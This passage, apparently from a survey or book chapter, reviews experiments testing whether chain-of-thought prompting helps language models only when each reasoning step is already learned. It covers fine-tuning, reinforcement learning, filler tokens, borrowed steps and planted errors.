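If researchers can choose the steps after seeing the result, the claim that chain-of-thought prompting helps only when the model has already learned each step fits every possible outcome and so predicts nothing. When a chain works, they can divide it until each step is something the model can surely do, such as copying a digit. When a chain fails, they can usually find a small operation that went wrong and count it as the unlearned step.

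To avoid this, researchers need to list the steps and measure the model's accuracy on each before they test the chain. They should pose each step with the same notation and length it will have in the chain. For the long expressions, this means testing how well the model copies an expression with 28 operations left, as well as whether it can add 5 and 1.

The work on Codex came close to testing this with multiplication. Before writing the prompt, the researchers measured how accurately Codex multiplied a one-digit number by a longer one. Accuracy dropped steeply once the longer number had more than three digits, so their procedure splits long numbers into groups of at most three. On products with seven digits, it reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 5.5% for an ordinary chain of thought. The researchers did not test a second prompt with groups of five or six digits, which Codex could not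 multiply reliably. If that prompt had failed, it would have been good evidence that the model must already have learned each step, because the researchers had identified the weak step in advance.

An invented task would make a cleaner test, and Stechly and colleagues used one. The model builds a string from a list of words, taking letter 1 from word 1, letter 2 from word 2 and so on. For each word, it has to note the word's position in the list, find the matching letter, and add it to the answer. GPT-4 Turbo got 1.8% of these problems right from the question alone and 26.0% when the prompt included worked examples showing these steps.

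Suppose a model performs these steps separately with accuracies of 99%, 85% and 99%. It should then get each word right about 83% of the time and a list of five words right about 40% of the time. If every step must be at least 95% accurate before a chain can help, the chain should do no better than direct answering. If the steps together only have to beat direct answering, the chain should help a great deal. If the model scores far below 40%, it can perform the steps but not combine them. Each outcome would count against at least one version of the claim.

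Researchers could also test each step twice, once on its own and once after demonstrations of that step. This would separate two meanings of "already learned": that the model could do the step before it saw the prompt, or only that it can do so after reading the examples. If demonstrations raised a step's accuracy from 40% to 95%, and the chain then worked, the prompt would have taught the step. That would contradict Tong and colleagues' claim that the step must be well learned in pretraining, but not the weaker claim that a model needs reliable steps when it writes its chain.

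The prompts in this section contained only a few worked examples, which may be too few to teach a difficult step. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) uses prompts with up to 128. Length is the main obstacle, since a single worked geometry problem can be about 30 times as long as an ordinary example without steps, and at most a few hundred worked examples fit in a prompt. With that many, researchers could test whether adding examples makes the model better at one step it hadn't learned or only at joining steps it already knew.

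## Training the steps or their combination

Further training can separate these two possibilities more cleanly than a longer prompt, because the researcher decides exactly what the extra examples contain. Fine-tuning can teach a model a sub-skill it lacked, such as adding six-digit numbers. It can also teach the format, meaning the wording and layout of the steps. Finally, it can teach the model to combine steps, which means recognising that a problem needs several, doing them in order and using each result in the next.

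The claim about learned steps concerns only sub-skills, but Tong and colleagues' fine-tuning may also have taught the model the format and how to combine the steps. Other researchers have trained models in ways that at least partly separate these three.

### Practice with written steps

In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) kept the sub-skills the same and varied whether models practised writing steps. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about an invented world of 2,000 items and 200 relations. Each fact links two items by a relation such as "capital". A two-fact question gives the first item and two relations, and the model has to find the final item.

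The models learned every fact, but the researchers left 5% of the facts out of the two-fact questions used in training. Each question in the hardest test combined two of these omitted facts. Yao and colleagues say that the pairs of relations in this test were also new, because the two sets have no facts in common. The lack of shared facts would not by itself make the pairs new.

One group of models was trained on two-fact questions paired with only the answer. After very long training, it could answer new questions about 95% of the facts, but it never learned to combine the 5% that had been set aside, even after millions of updates to its weights. The other group, which wrote the connecting item before the answer, was nearly perfect on new questions about the 95% within about 4,000 updates and could also combine the set-aside facts.

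Both groups had the same sub-skills, so the difference came from learning the format, learning to combine the steps, or having the connecting item written down at test time. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the direct-answer group never had a chance to write steps. Balesni and colleagues' test with Llama suggests that practice matters, since the model had learned the invented facts but combined them much less well when its training contained no written chains.

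The practice need not be extensive or perfect. Yao and colleagues varied the number of two-fact questions from one per thousand single facts to more than twelve per fact. With fewer questions, the models generally learned to join set-aside facts sooner, but with too few they had trouble learning to join facts at all. The researchers also put wrong items into some of the training chains for a two-layer model. When only the final item was wrong, in fewer than 20% of chains, the model did about as well as before. Making both the middle and final items wrong did much more damage, even at rates of 5% and 10%. The model can still learn the first step from a chain with a wrong ending, but it can't learn either step, or how they connect, from a chain with two random items.

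### A failure with two transformations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, came to a much more pessimistic conclusion. They also trained models from scratch with written steps, but the task was to transform short strings of letters. One transformation shifts each letter by 13, as in the cipher experiments, and the other, a rotation, moves the first letter to the end. APPL becomes NCCY after the shift and CCYN after both.

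The researchers trained models on some combinations of two transformations and tested them on a different combination. The table shows the percentage of intermediate strings and of final answers that were correct.

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Intermediate string | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except rotating twice | Rotate, rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
| All except shifting twice | Shift, shift | 100 | 0.01 |
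| Shift, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0 | 100 |
| Rotate, shift | Shift, rotate | 0 | 100 |

In the first two rows, the models did the first step perfectly but got the second wrong, apparently because they followed the most similar combination from training. In the last two rows, they applied the steps in the order they had learned, so the intermediate string was wrong. The answer was still right because shifting and rotating give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from training and only looks like logical inference, and they call it "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

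If this is right, it is strong evidence that learning each step is not sufficient. The models in the first two rows had practised each transformation as both a first and a second step, and still could not do one of them twice. But with only two transformations and one combination missing, the training data allow a shortcut. If the missing combination is rotating twice, every training problem that starts with a rotation continues with a shift. A model can therefore learn to shift after every rotation without using the second instruction, a rule that fits all of the training data but fails on the whole test. Such a rule would be much less useful to Yao and colleagues' models, which had to handle 200 relations.

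Fine-tuning with unseen data equal to about 0.015% of the total was generally enough for the models to handle the new transformations. If the total is all 456,976 four-letter strings, that is about 70 examples, which is probably too few to teach a model to rotate letters from nothing. Where the model already knew both transformations, the examples more probably taught it that the second instruction matters, and so to combine skills it already had.

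In another test in the paper, whose result is harder to explain away, models trained only on problems with one transformation did well on those but failed on problems with two, and vice versa. Practising single steps evidently did not teach these models to take two in a row, though they had also never seen a prompt with two instructions.

It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that letter strings lack the variety of natural language, and that nobody outside the companies knows what commercial models were trained on. In their tests, models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights behaved alike, and so did Llama 3 8B and a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. A bigger model can still take a shortcut if its training data contains one. The variety of the training data may matter more than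 model size. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several controlled studies in which transformers trained on varied enough data generalised to many combinations they had never seen.

The theorem in the paper doesn't settle the matter. It bounds the expected error on test problems by

training error + 2BΔ + a sampling term,

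where B is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the test problems differ from the training problems. When no test problem could have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the worst possible error. It therefore allows any result at all for a new combination, including Yao and colleagues' success.

### When chains in training do harm

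A model can also become too dependent on the format. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2025), Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues trained transformers with up to 730 million weights on 6.4 million prompts. Each prompt contained 40 examples of a procedure that appeared in no other prompt, so the models practised learning procedures from examples. The researchers varied how many of the examples included a chain of thought.

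The largest model trained with a chain in every example got about 93% of test questions right when all 39 demonstrations had chains, but only 18% when none did. A model that had seen chains in a third of its training examples, on average, got about 78% right without any in the prompt. The harm from "excessive" chains is therefore limited to prompts with few or no chains to imitate, and the researchers still recommend training mostly or entirely on chains when prompts will be full of them. A model trained only on direct answers did about as well by answering directly, so the 78% doesn't show any advantage for chains.

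The next experiment tested pretrained models on a string puzzle. Each problem gives four random strings of eight letters. A step takes two of the available strings, joins their second halves, and moves every letter one place forward in the alphabet. Three such steps produce the answer. Eight Qwen2.5 models, two of them distilled from a reasoning model, solved none of the problems, even with 39 worked demonstrations in the prompt. This is one of the clearer cases in which correct chains didn't help models that hadn't learned a step, although the models couldn't answer directly either.

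Kothapalli and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on 1,000 prompts in which every example included a chain. Those prompts contain 120,000 instances of the step. The table shows the results on 10,000 new questions.

| Model | Correct final answers | Share of these with both earlier steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 44 | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,551 | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,752 | about 80% |

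For the smallest model, 4.5% is two of 44 correct answers. In 32 of the 44, both earlier steps were wrong. The puzzle's design may explain this, so it doesn't prove that the written steps had no effect. The last step draws two strings from six, only two of which are earlier results, so a random draw would use neither of them in about 40% of problems. In 40 of the 44 problems, the final answer didn't depend on the first step, so the model seems to have succeeded mainly where it could get a step wrong without affecting the answer.

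The 7-billion-weight model went from zero to 68%, so fine-tuning made the chain usable. But the same 1,000 prompts taught the step, the layout and how the steps connect, so the experiment can't show which of these the model had lacked. Even after fine-tuning, joining the steps was probably not the whole problem, because only about 30% of the model's wrong answers came after two correct steps.

### Rewarding correct answers to combined problems

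The cleanest test of combining steps comes from reinforcement learning, which leaves the model to find the steps itself. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or repeating every character. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, so that a model could not guess what a function did from its name.

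First they taught all 25 functions to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They showed the model each function's definition, collected its correct worked answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the definition removed. This method is called rejection fine-tuning because it discards the wrong answers. After this round, the model had to know what a function did from its name alone.

In the second round, some copies of this model trained on problems that required applying a single function, and others on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. The researchers used only some of the functions in this round and tested the models on the rest. The table shows accuracy in percent.

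| Second round of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |

The model in the top row applied single functions correctly about 90% of the time. If combining them had caused no extra errors, it would have got about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples right. It scored less than a third of the expected figure on pairs and got almost no triples right. All of the models had the same first round of training and wrote out their reasoning, so their sub-skills and format were similar. The top model lacked the ability to combine functions reliably, and this is the strongest evidence in these studies that knowing every step is not enough.

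The errors support this reading, because accuracy on individual steps became the main limit only after the model had learned to combine them. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the model's answers to three-function problems. Before the model was trained with reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of its answers ignored that one function was inside another, and more than a third misread how the functions were nested. After training, no answers ignored the nesting, and the most common failure, at 55%, was a mistake in applying one of the functions.

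He and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on exercises with data structures, the standard ways of organising information in a program. A single-step exercise might ask the model to insert 4 at a given place in the list 1, 2, 3, and a combined one might ask for an insertion, a deletion and another insertion. With the same number of training updates, reinforcement learning on single steps brought little or no improvement on the combined exercises, while training on combined exercises improved both kinds. The difference was greatest when the model had to work out several branches and merge them. Every version was nearly perfect on the separate steps, but the one trained on single steps scored almost zero on the longer combined problems. *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics problems, also reports that models trained on two skills separately usually failed when a solution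 needed both.

He and colleagues offer a formula that helps explain why high step accuracy can mislead. If ε is the model's error rate on the steps it practised, then

probability that the chain fails ≤ C × ε.

The factor C compares how often each kind of step occurs in a full chain with how often it occurred among the practice steps. Suppose a model gets 99% of its practice steps right, but all its errors fall on one kind of step that makes up 1% of them. If every chain contains that step once, C is at least 100 and the bound reaches 100%. Every chain would fail, even though the model seemed to have learned the steps almost perfectly. Even when each kind of step is as common in practice as in the chains, C equals the number of steps in a chain, so small errors still add up over a long chain.

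Some apparent failures to combine steps could thus be failures on individual steps that rarely appear in single-step training, such as deleting an item from a structure that five earlier operations have rearranged. The remedy would be to train the model on single steps with inputs taken from the middle of real chains. If the combined exercises then worked, the model would have been missing a sub-skill rather than the ability to combine steps.

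### New skills or old ones joined?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or just makes a model more likely to use the ones it has. A common test is to let the trained and untrained models try each problem many times and count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. If training only made existing solutions more frequent, the untrained model should catch up as the number of attempts grows.

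Yuan and colleagues found that, with more attempts, the model not trained on combinations caught up on easy problems but not on hard ones. With five nested functions, the advantage of the model trained on combinations grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, got a similar result by training Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. After training, the model found solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before.

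Abdulsalam and colleagues also followed the process in a small transformer that they had pretrained on chains of simple symbol replacements. Reinforcement learning first made the single replacements more reliable. Then the model began to merge several of them into one valid step, which it reused on other problems. Developing such strategies depended on whether pretraining had arranged the simple replacements into procedures. Whether a merged step counts as new is partly a matter of definition, since it consists entirely of old parts. Merging also complicates the claim that chain-of-thought prompting helps only when the model has already learned each step, because a computation that takes three steps before reinforcement learning may be a single sub-skill after it.

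Models do not always learn to combine steps from rewards alone. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment with chains of algebra problems in which each part needs the previous part's result. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model's earlier fine-tuning had included examples with two parts. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

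One possible explanation is that a model learns nothing from rewards until it gets some answers right. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model probably solved now and then by luck. A model that has never joined two parts may never finish a chain of three to five, so it would have no successes to reinforce. If so, a model needs some ability to join parts before rewards can improve it, and the two results differ only in whether the model started with enough.

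Learning the steps first seems to make them easier to combine. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models fine-tuned on two component skills gained more from later reinforcement learning than models fine-tuned on the combined task, and as few as 50 combined examples improved them significantly. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* likewise attributes the gains from reinforcement learning on unfamiliar problems to new arrangements of familiar steps. But Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse the ability to combine skills with the ability to solve longer problems of the same kind. This objection doesn't apply to Yuan and colleagues' 64% on pairs, because those pairs were no longer than the ones in training and used different functions.

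### Has training one missing step made a chain work?

The most direct test of the claim would start with a correct chain that does no better than direct answering. The researcher would find the one step the model can't do, train the model on that step alone, and try the same chain again. If the chain now helped, the missing step would have caused the earlier failure. None of these studies ran this test. The table shows what differed between the groups each study compared.

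| Comparison | Sub-skills | Format | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues: written steps or answers only | Same | Different | Different |
| Zhao and colleagues: before and after a few examples of a missing combination | Same | Same | Different |
| Kothapalli and colleagues: word puzzle before and after fine-tuning | Different | Different | Different |
| Yuan and colleagues: rewards for single functions or for pairs | Similar | Same | Different |
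| Yuan and colleagues: Countdown with or without training on its basic skills | Different | Different | Same |

Countdown, in the last row, comes closest. In this puzzle, the player has to reach a target number using each given number once. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of Llama that had both learned to combine string functions through reinforcement learning. One had also been fine-tuned on the simplest Countdown problems, which use two numbers, while the other had never trained on the puzzle. On problems with three numbers, the first version got about 35% right and the second failed completely.

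With the same training in combining steps, adding the basic skills turned failure into partial success, as the claim predicts. But the basic skills could not replace that training. A model with the Countdown skills scored about 17% without reinforcement learning and only about 20% with reinforcement learning on single string functions.

But the two-number problems taught more than one missing step. They also taught the model the puzzle's goal and how to lay out an answer, which may have been the larger part of what it learned. Llama 3.1 8B can add and subtract two-digit numbers without fine-tuning, so arithmetic probably doesn't explain its complete failure on three-number problems. It may have been unable to search for a suitable combination, or it may have given its answers in the wrong form after so much training on strings. The comparison also doesn't include direct answers, so it shows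 that the training made the model better at Countdown, but not that it made a useless chain useful.

Zhao and colleagues could have run the test with little extra work. Some of their models had trained only on shifting twice and failed when the second step was a rotation, so rotation was the only step missing. They could have taught these models rotation by itself, as a problem with one transformation, and then tried the two-step chain again. Their one-step models did poorly on two steps, so the chain might well have kept failing, which would have shown that the missing step was only part of what the model needed.

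## Chains with wrong, empty or borrowed steps

In most of the experiments so far, the model had to carry out the steps of its chain, whether or not it had learned them. Researchers have also tested prompts that show nonsensical steps, replace the steps with dots, or supply steps written by a stronger model. If chains still help under these conditions, a model may not have to perform every step itself, and the "only" in Tong and colleagues' claim becomes hard to defend.

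### Wrong steps in the demonstrations

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the demonstrations from Wei and colleagues' prompt so that the reasoning no longer made sense. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct chain adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The rewritten demonstration keeps the question and the final answer but changes the steps between them. It finds that the sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 10 + 35 = 45, and concludes that 45 − 6 = 39 are left, although the 6 appears in neither the question nor the earlier steps.

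The researchers used 800 problems from GSM8K to test two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They also tried demonstrations with steps in the wrong order and others with steps for solving a different problem. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Steps in the demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct answering) | 15.4 | 15.2 |
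| Correct | 48.5 | 54.5 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 51.5 |
| Numbers and wording in the wrong order | 23.1 | 31.0 |
| About a different problem | 11.0 | 16.2 |

Demonstrations with invalid reasoning kept about 73% of the older model's gain over direct answering and 92% of the newer model's. Relevance to the question mattered far more. In the last row, the demonstration answers the chocolate question with a sound calculation about the length of Patricia's hair, and the whole benefit disappears. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the chains the older model wrote after such demonstrations and found that 15 were off topic, many of them about cats and dogs or passengers and buses.

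The model therefore wrote irrelevant steps when its demonstrations contained them, but it did not copy invalid logic. After invalid demonstrations, nearly all the chains that reached a correct answer used valid steps, and they closely resembled those the model wrote after correct demonstrations. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason about such problems in pretraining. The demonstrations mainly prompted it to write steps, in order, about the question.

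This result is about what demonstrations convey. It doesn't show that a model can reach correct answers through wrong steps of its own, because the steps that produced the answers were correct. The model could presumably already do those steps, which fits the claim about learned steps quite well.

Prabhakar and colleagues found the same with shift ciphers. They replaced the decoded letters in the demonstration with random ones, so that f, g, n and l were decoded as w, a, b and i, but the answer was still "stay". In another prompt, the description specified a shift of 13 but the demonstration used 14. GPT-4 did about as well with either prompt as with a correct demonstration. Both prompts still described the cipher correctly, so GPT-4 could take the rule from the description and the layout from the demonstration.

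A model that has to learn a procedure from its prompt should be much more sensitive to errors in the demonstrations, as Codex was when its examples of long addition contained wrong digits. The drop in accuracy from corrupted demonstrations therefore roughly measures how much the model learns from the prompt. Tong and colleagues could have tested their grounded chain this way, by putting wrong digits in the demonstrations. Unchanged accuracy would have meant that the model had learned the chain during fine-tuning and that the demonstrations only prompted the model to use it.

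### Models trained on wrong steps

Models trained to write wrong steps themselves are a harder case for the claim. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes transformers trained from scratch on problems, solutions and the steps between them, in a format that a program can check. Models trained on correct steps did much better than models trained on solutions alone. But models trained on steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports a similar result for pretrained Llama and Qwen models that answer factual questions. Fine-tuning on wrong steps followed by correct answers worked better than fine-tuning on correct steps.

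If the written steps are wrong, the answer can't come from composing them. The models may have used the extra text to do more computation, or the training may have taught them to work out the answer while ignoring the text. Either way, these results count against the general claim that a chain helps only through the content of its steps. They are weaker evidence about prompting, because these models were trained on many examples that paired useless steps with correct answers. A model prompted with only a few demonstrations hasn't had that training.

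The effect also seems to depend on the task. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of artificial school mathematics problems, valid steps in the training data substantially improved accuracy on problems unlike those in training. But as problems became less familiar, even models trained only on valid steps wrote more invalid ones, and a correct answer became weaker evidence of a valid chain. Doubling the amount of training did not change this.

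### Empty steps

Removing the content of the steps is a more direct test of whether it matters. Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to decode each letter in turn but write an asterisk instead of the result. One version of the prompt used a demonstration that contained only asterisks. The other showed the decoded letters first, then repeated the example with asterisks, and told GPT-4 to think of each letter without writing it down.

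Neither version did better than direct answering, which had failed at most shifts, so the layout and extra tokens did not help without the letters. GPT-4 often wrote likely words related to codes and computers, such as "encryption" and "Javascript".

Older models generally couldn't use filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them. It also shows that filler can work as well as a written chain on certain tasks if the model has been trained to use it. These results left open whether larger models might learn to use filler without special training.

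Some recent models answer more accurately when the prompt contains filler text or repeats the problem. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes tests on 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems, which the models had to answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right with neither filler nor repeats, 51.0% when the prompt counted from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer, and 51.2% when the prompt stated the problem five times. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting.

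When Opus 4.5 could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the problems, a gain of about 45 points, compared with 6 from filler. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because filler that counted to 3,000 gave 50.2%, slightly less than filler that counted to 300.

Results for other models vary widely. The next table, from the same source, shows percentage accuracy on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations.

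| Model | Direct answering | Counting to 100 first | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

Filler greatly improved the scores of two of these models but sharply lowered Gemini 3 Pro's, while repetition raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 15 points. Neither filler nor repetition helped GPT-4, which is consistent with the asterisk result.

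Repeating a question, however, can help a model process it. A language model reads from left to right, so it processes the beginning of a question before it has seen the end. When it reads a second copy, it has already seen the whole question. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that repeating the prompt helped every model tested, while padding it with full stops to the same length did not. On one specially designed task, repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%. So only the gains from filler are good evidence that meaningless text can help.

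Smaller models may gain from filler too, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports improvements of up to 12.4 points from adding spaces, dashes or similar characters, with smaller models usually gaining more. In the mathematics tests, by contrast, weak models gained little. The 12.4 points is the best result from many combinations of model, character and length, so the typical gain is smaller.

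### Steps the model takes silently

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what happens inside a model while it reads filler. They tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with downloadable weights, on tasks that included adding two facts (the atomic numbers of two elements) and solving chains of simple equations, such as finding 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. On the equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gain on adding two facts was much smaller, from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3. Filler helped when it came between the question and the answer, but not when it came before the question.

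The researchers used the logit lens, a method that converts the activity at some point inside the model into the word the model would output if it stopped there. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing, which means it had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

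Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on this activity by copying it at the filler positions from one question to another. In one test, where the questions added the same number to different facts, the model with 100 dots gave the other question's answer 13% of the time. In the equations, the swap changed the answer in about 35% of cases, but the model gave the other question's answer in only 6%. The model therefore used information at the filler positions, but that information was usually not enough to determine the answer alone.

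Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, could also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues showed it examples with filler and told it not to reason in words, and it complied in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% with no filler to 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 numbers counted in order.

Taken literally, "only" is false, because writing text with no reasoning steps, such as a row of dots, can make a model's answers more accurate. A defender could reply that the claim covers only chains that contain reasoning steps. This narrower claim still stands, and the logit lens results give it some support, because the models seem to have computed the intermediate values without writing them down. A model that couldn't double 51 or subtract 21 from the result presumably couldn't do so while writing dots either.

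Silent steps complicate the usual comparison with direct answering because part of a chain's benefit may come from its extra length. A fairer baseline would put filler of the same length before the answer. Prystawski and colleagues tested a similar condition with irrelevant steps, which made no difference. For Opus 4.5 on competition problems, using the filler baseline would reduce the 45-point gain by about 6 points, so most of the benefit would still come from the content of the steps.

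### Borrowed steps

A model that can't perform a step may still be able to use its result. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, tested this with problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. They gave weak models the first part of a stronger model's chain and let them finish it. One weak model, Qwen3-0.6B, has only about 600 million weights. It received partial chains from Qwen3-32B, a larger model of the same family, and from GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes quite differently.

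The weak models began to solve problems they had previously failed when given as little as 20% of the chain. Chains from models in the same family helped more, but Qwen3-0.6B also improved significantly with chains from GPT-OSS-20B. Two models not trained for long reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, improved similarly when given part of a short solution by the much larger Qwen3-235B.

Bachmann and colleagues illustrate how one step can make a problem easy with the identity

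n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)².

Someone who knows this identity needs only simple arithmetic to find the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1. They put n = 28 into n² + 3n + 1 and get 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. The identity is hard to discover.

A small part of a chain can therefore make a large difference if it contains the hardest step. Suppose a chain has five steps, and a model gets the first right 2% of the time and each of the others 95% of the time. The model solves about 1.6% of problems by itself, and about 81% if someone supplies the first step.

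This result doesn't conflict with the seven-digit addition experiment, because there the model had to carry out every step itself, while here it only has to use the supplied steps and do the rest. The gain shows that a chain can help a model that hasn't learned every step, as long as someone else performs the missing ones. The model still needs to have learned the steps it performs itself.

Some of the gain from a borrowed part may come from it containing the answer. Reasoning models often reach the answer, then check it and try other approaches, so the first fifth of a long chain could already include it. This is less likely with the short solutions from Qwen3-235B. Counting the cases where the answer appears in the borrowed part, and then excluding them, would show how much of the gain comes from useful steps.

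Bachmann and colleagues also measured which parts of a chain mattered. They define the potential of a partial chain c for a question x as

pot(c; x) = the probability that the model reaches the correct answer when it continues from c.

To estimate a partial chain's potential, the researchers had the model finish it 128 times. If the potential jumps after a step, the model often fails to get past that point by itself. If the potential stays level, either the model can reliably produce the step itself or the step is useless.

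The hard steps weren't always the ones a person would expect. In one problem, Aya walks 9 kilometres and stops for t minutes at a coffee shop. The whole trip takes 4 hours at speed s, and 2 hours 24 minutes at s + 2. When a small Qwen2.5 model set up the equations and solved them for s, the potential rose only slightly. It rose much more when the model put s back into an equation to find t, which most people would find much easier.

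Some chains ended in a correct answer but contributed nothing to it, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the chain produced it. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long solution during which the potential stayed flat, then gave the correct answer, 80, in output that described the answer as a guess. In about 20% of the Qwen2.5-1.5B chains that ended in a correct answer, the potential rose only at the very end, a pattern that Bachmann and colleagues connect with guessing.

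### When a wrong step changes the answer

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how much an answer depends on the steps before it by planting errors in chains that had led to correct answers. They changed one step, for instance by replacing a 2 with a 7, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The table shows how often, in percent, the model then gave a wrong answer. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

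| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Planted errors hurt Gemma and Llama more on tasks that the model found harder. Because the errors on GSM8K were changed numbers and operations, while those on the other two sets were false statements, Jia and Mu also compared errors of the same kind. Changed numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a set of harder arithmetic problems. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a reasoning model's output, recovered much more often, as did the reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task.

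Jia and Mu call the chains on easy tasks "decorative" because Gemma usually reached the correct answer despite the planted error. The test shows that no single step was essential, but "decorative" goes too far if it means the model didn't need a chain. After the error, the model could still take the numbers from the original question and write correct steps. To show that the whole chain was unnecessary, the researchers would have to compare it with direct answering.

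The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of the labels and attributed a wrong answer to the planted error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Most of the difference came from correct answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. The order of the three sets was the same in the sample. The result for hard arithmetic is less prone to this problem because its answers are whole numbers, which are easy to score.

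These recoveries change how reliable the steps have to be. The formula p^K assumes that one error ruins the answer. If the model instead recovers from a fraction r of its errors, each step effectively succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p)r.

A chain of five steps, each 80% accurate, would succeed 33% of the time if no error were repaired. It would succeed 96% of the time with Gemma's recovery rate on GSM8K (about 96%), but only 50% of the time with its rate on hard arithmetic (about 36%). Poorly learned steps thus do more harm on tasks that the model finds harder.

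Models probably recover from their own errors at lower rates than these. Jia and Mu planted errors only in problems that the model had first answered correctly, so it had already shown that it could do the step they spoiled. A model's own errors tend to fall on steps it can't do reliably, where it is less likely to notice or correct them.

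## Chain-of-thought as a series of in-context updates

Each step in a chain of thought depends on the text before it, so a model that recovers from a planted error has to continue from text that contains the error. Tong and colleagues base their theory on this dependence. They describe a chain as a series of in-context updates, where an update is the change in the model's next prediction when a new step is added to the prompt.

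Call the prompt at step k z^(k), and the model's output for that prompt M(z^(k)). The next prompt is

z^(k+1) = f(z^(k), M(z^(k))),

where f adds the output to the end of the prompt. For 1234561 + 1323212, z^(0) contains the demonstrations and the question. The model might write 1234561 = 1234560 + 1 as its first step. That line becomes part of z^(1), from which the model predicts the second step. It eventually predicts the answer from a prompt that contains all the earlier steps.

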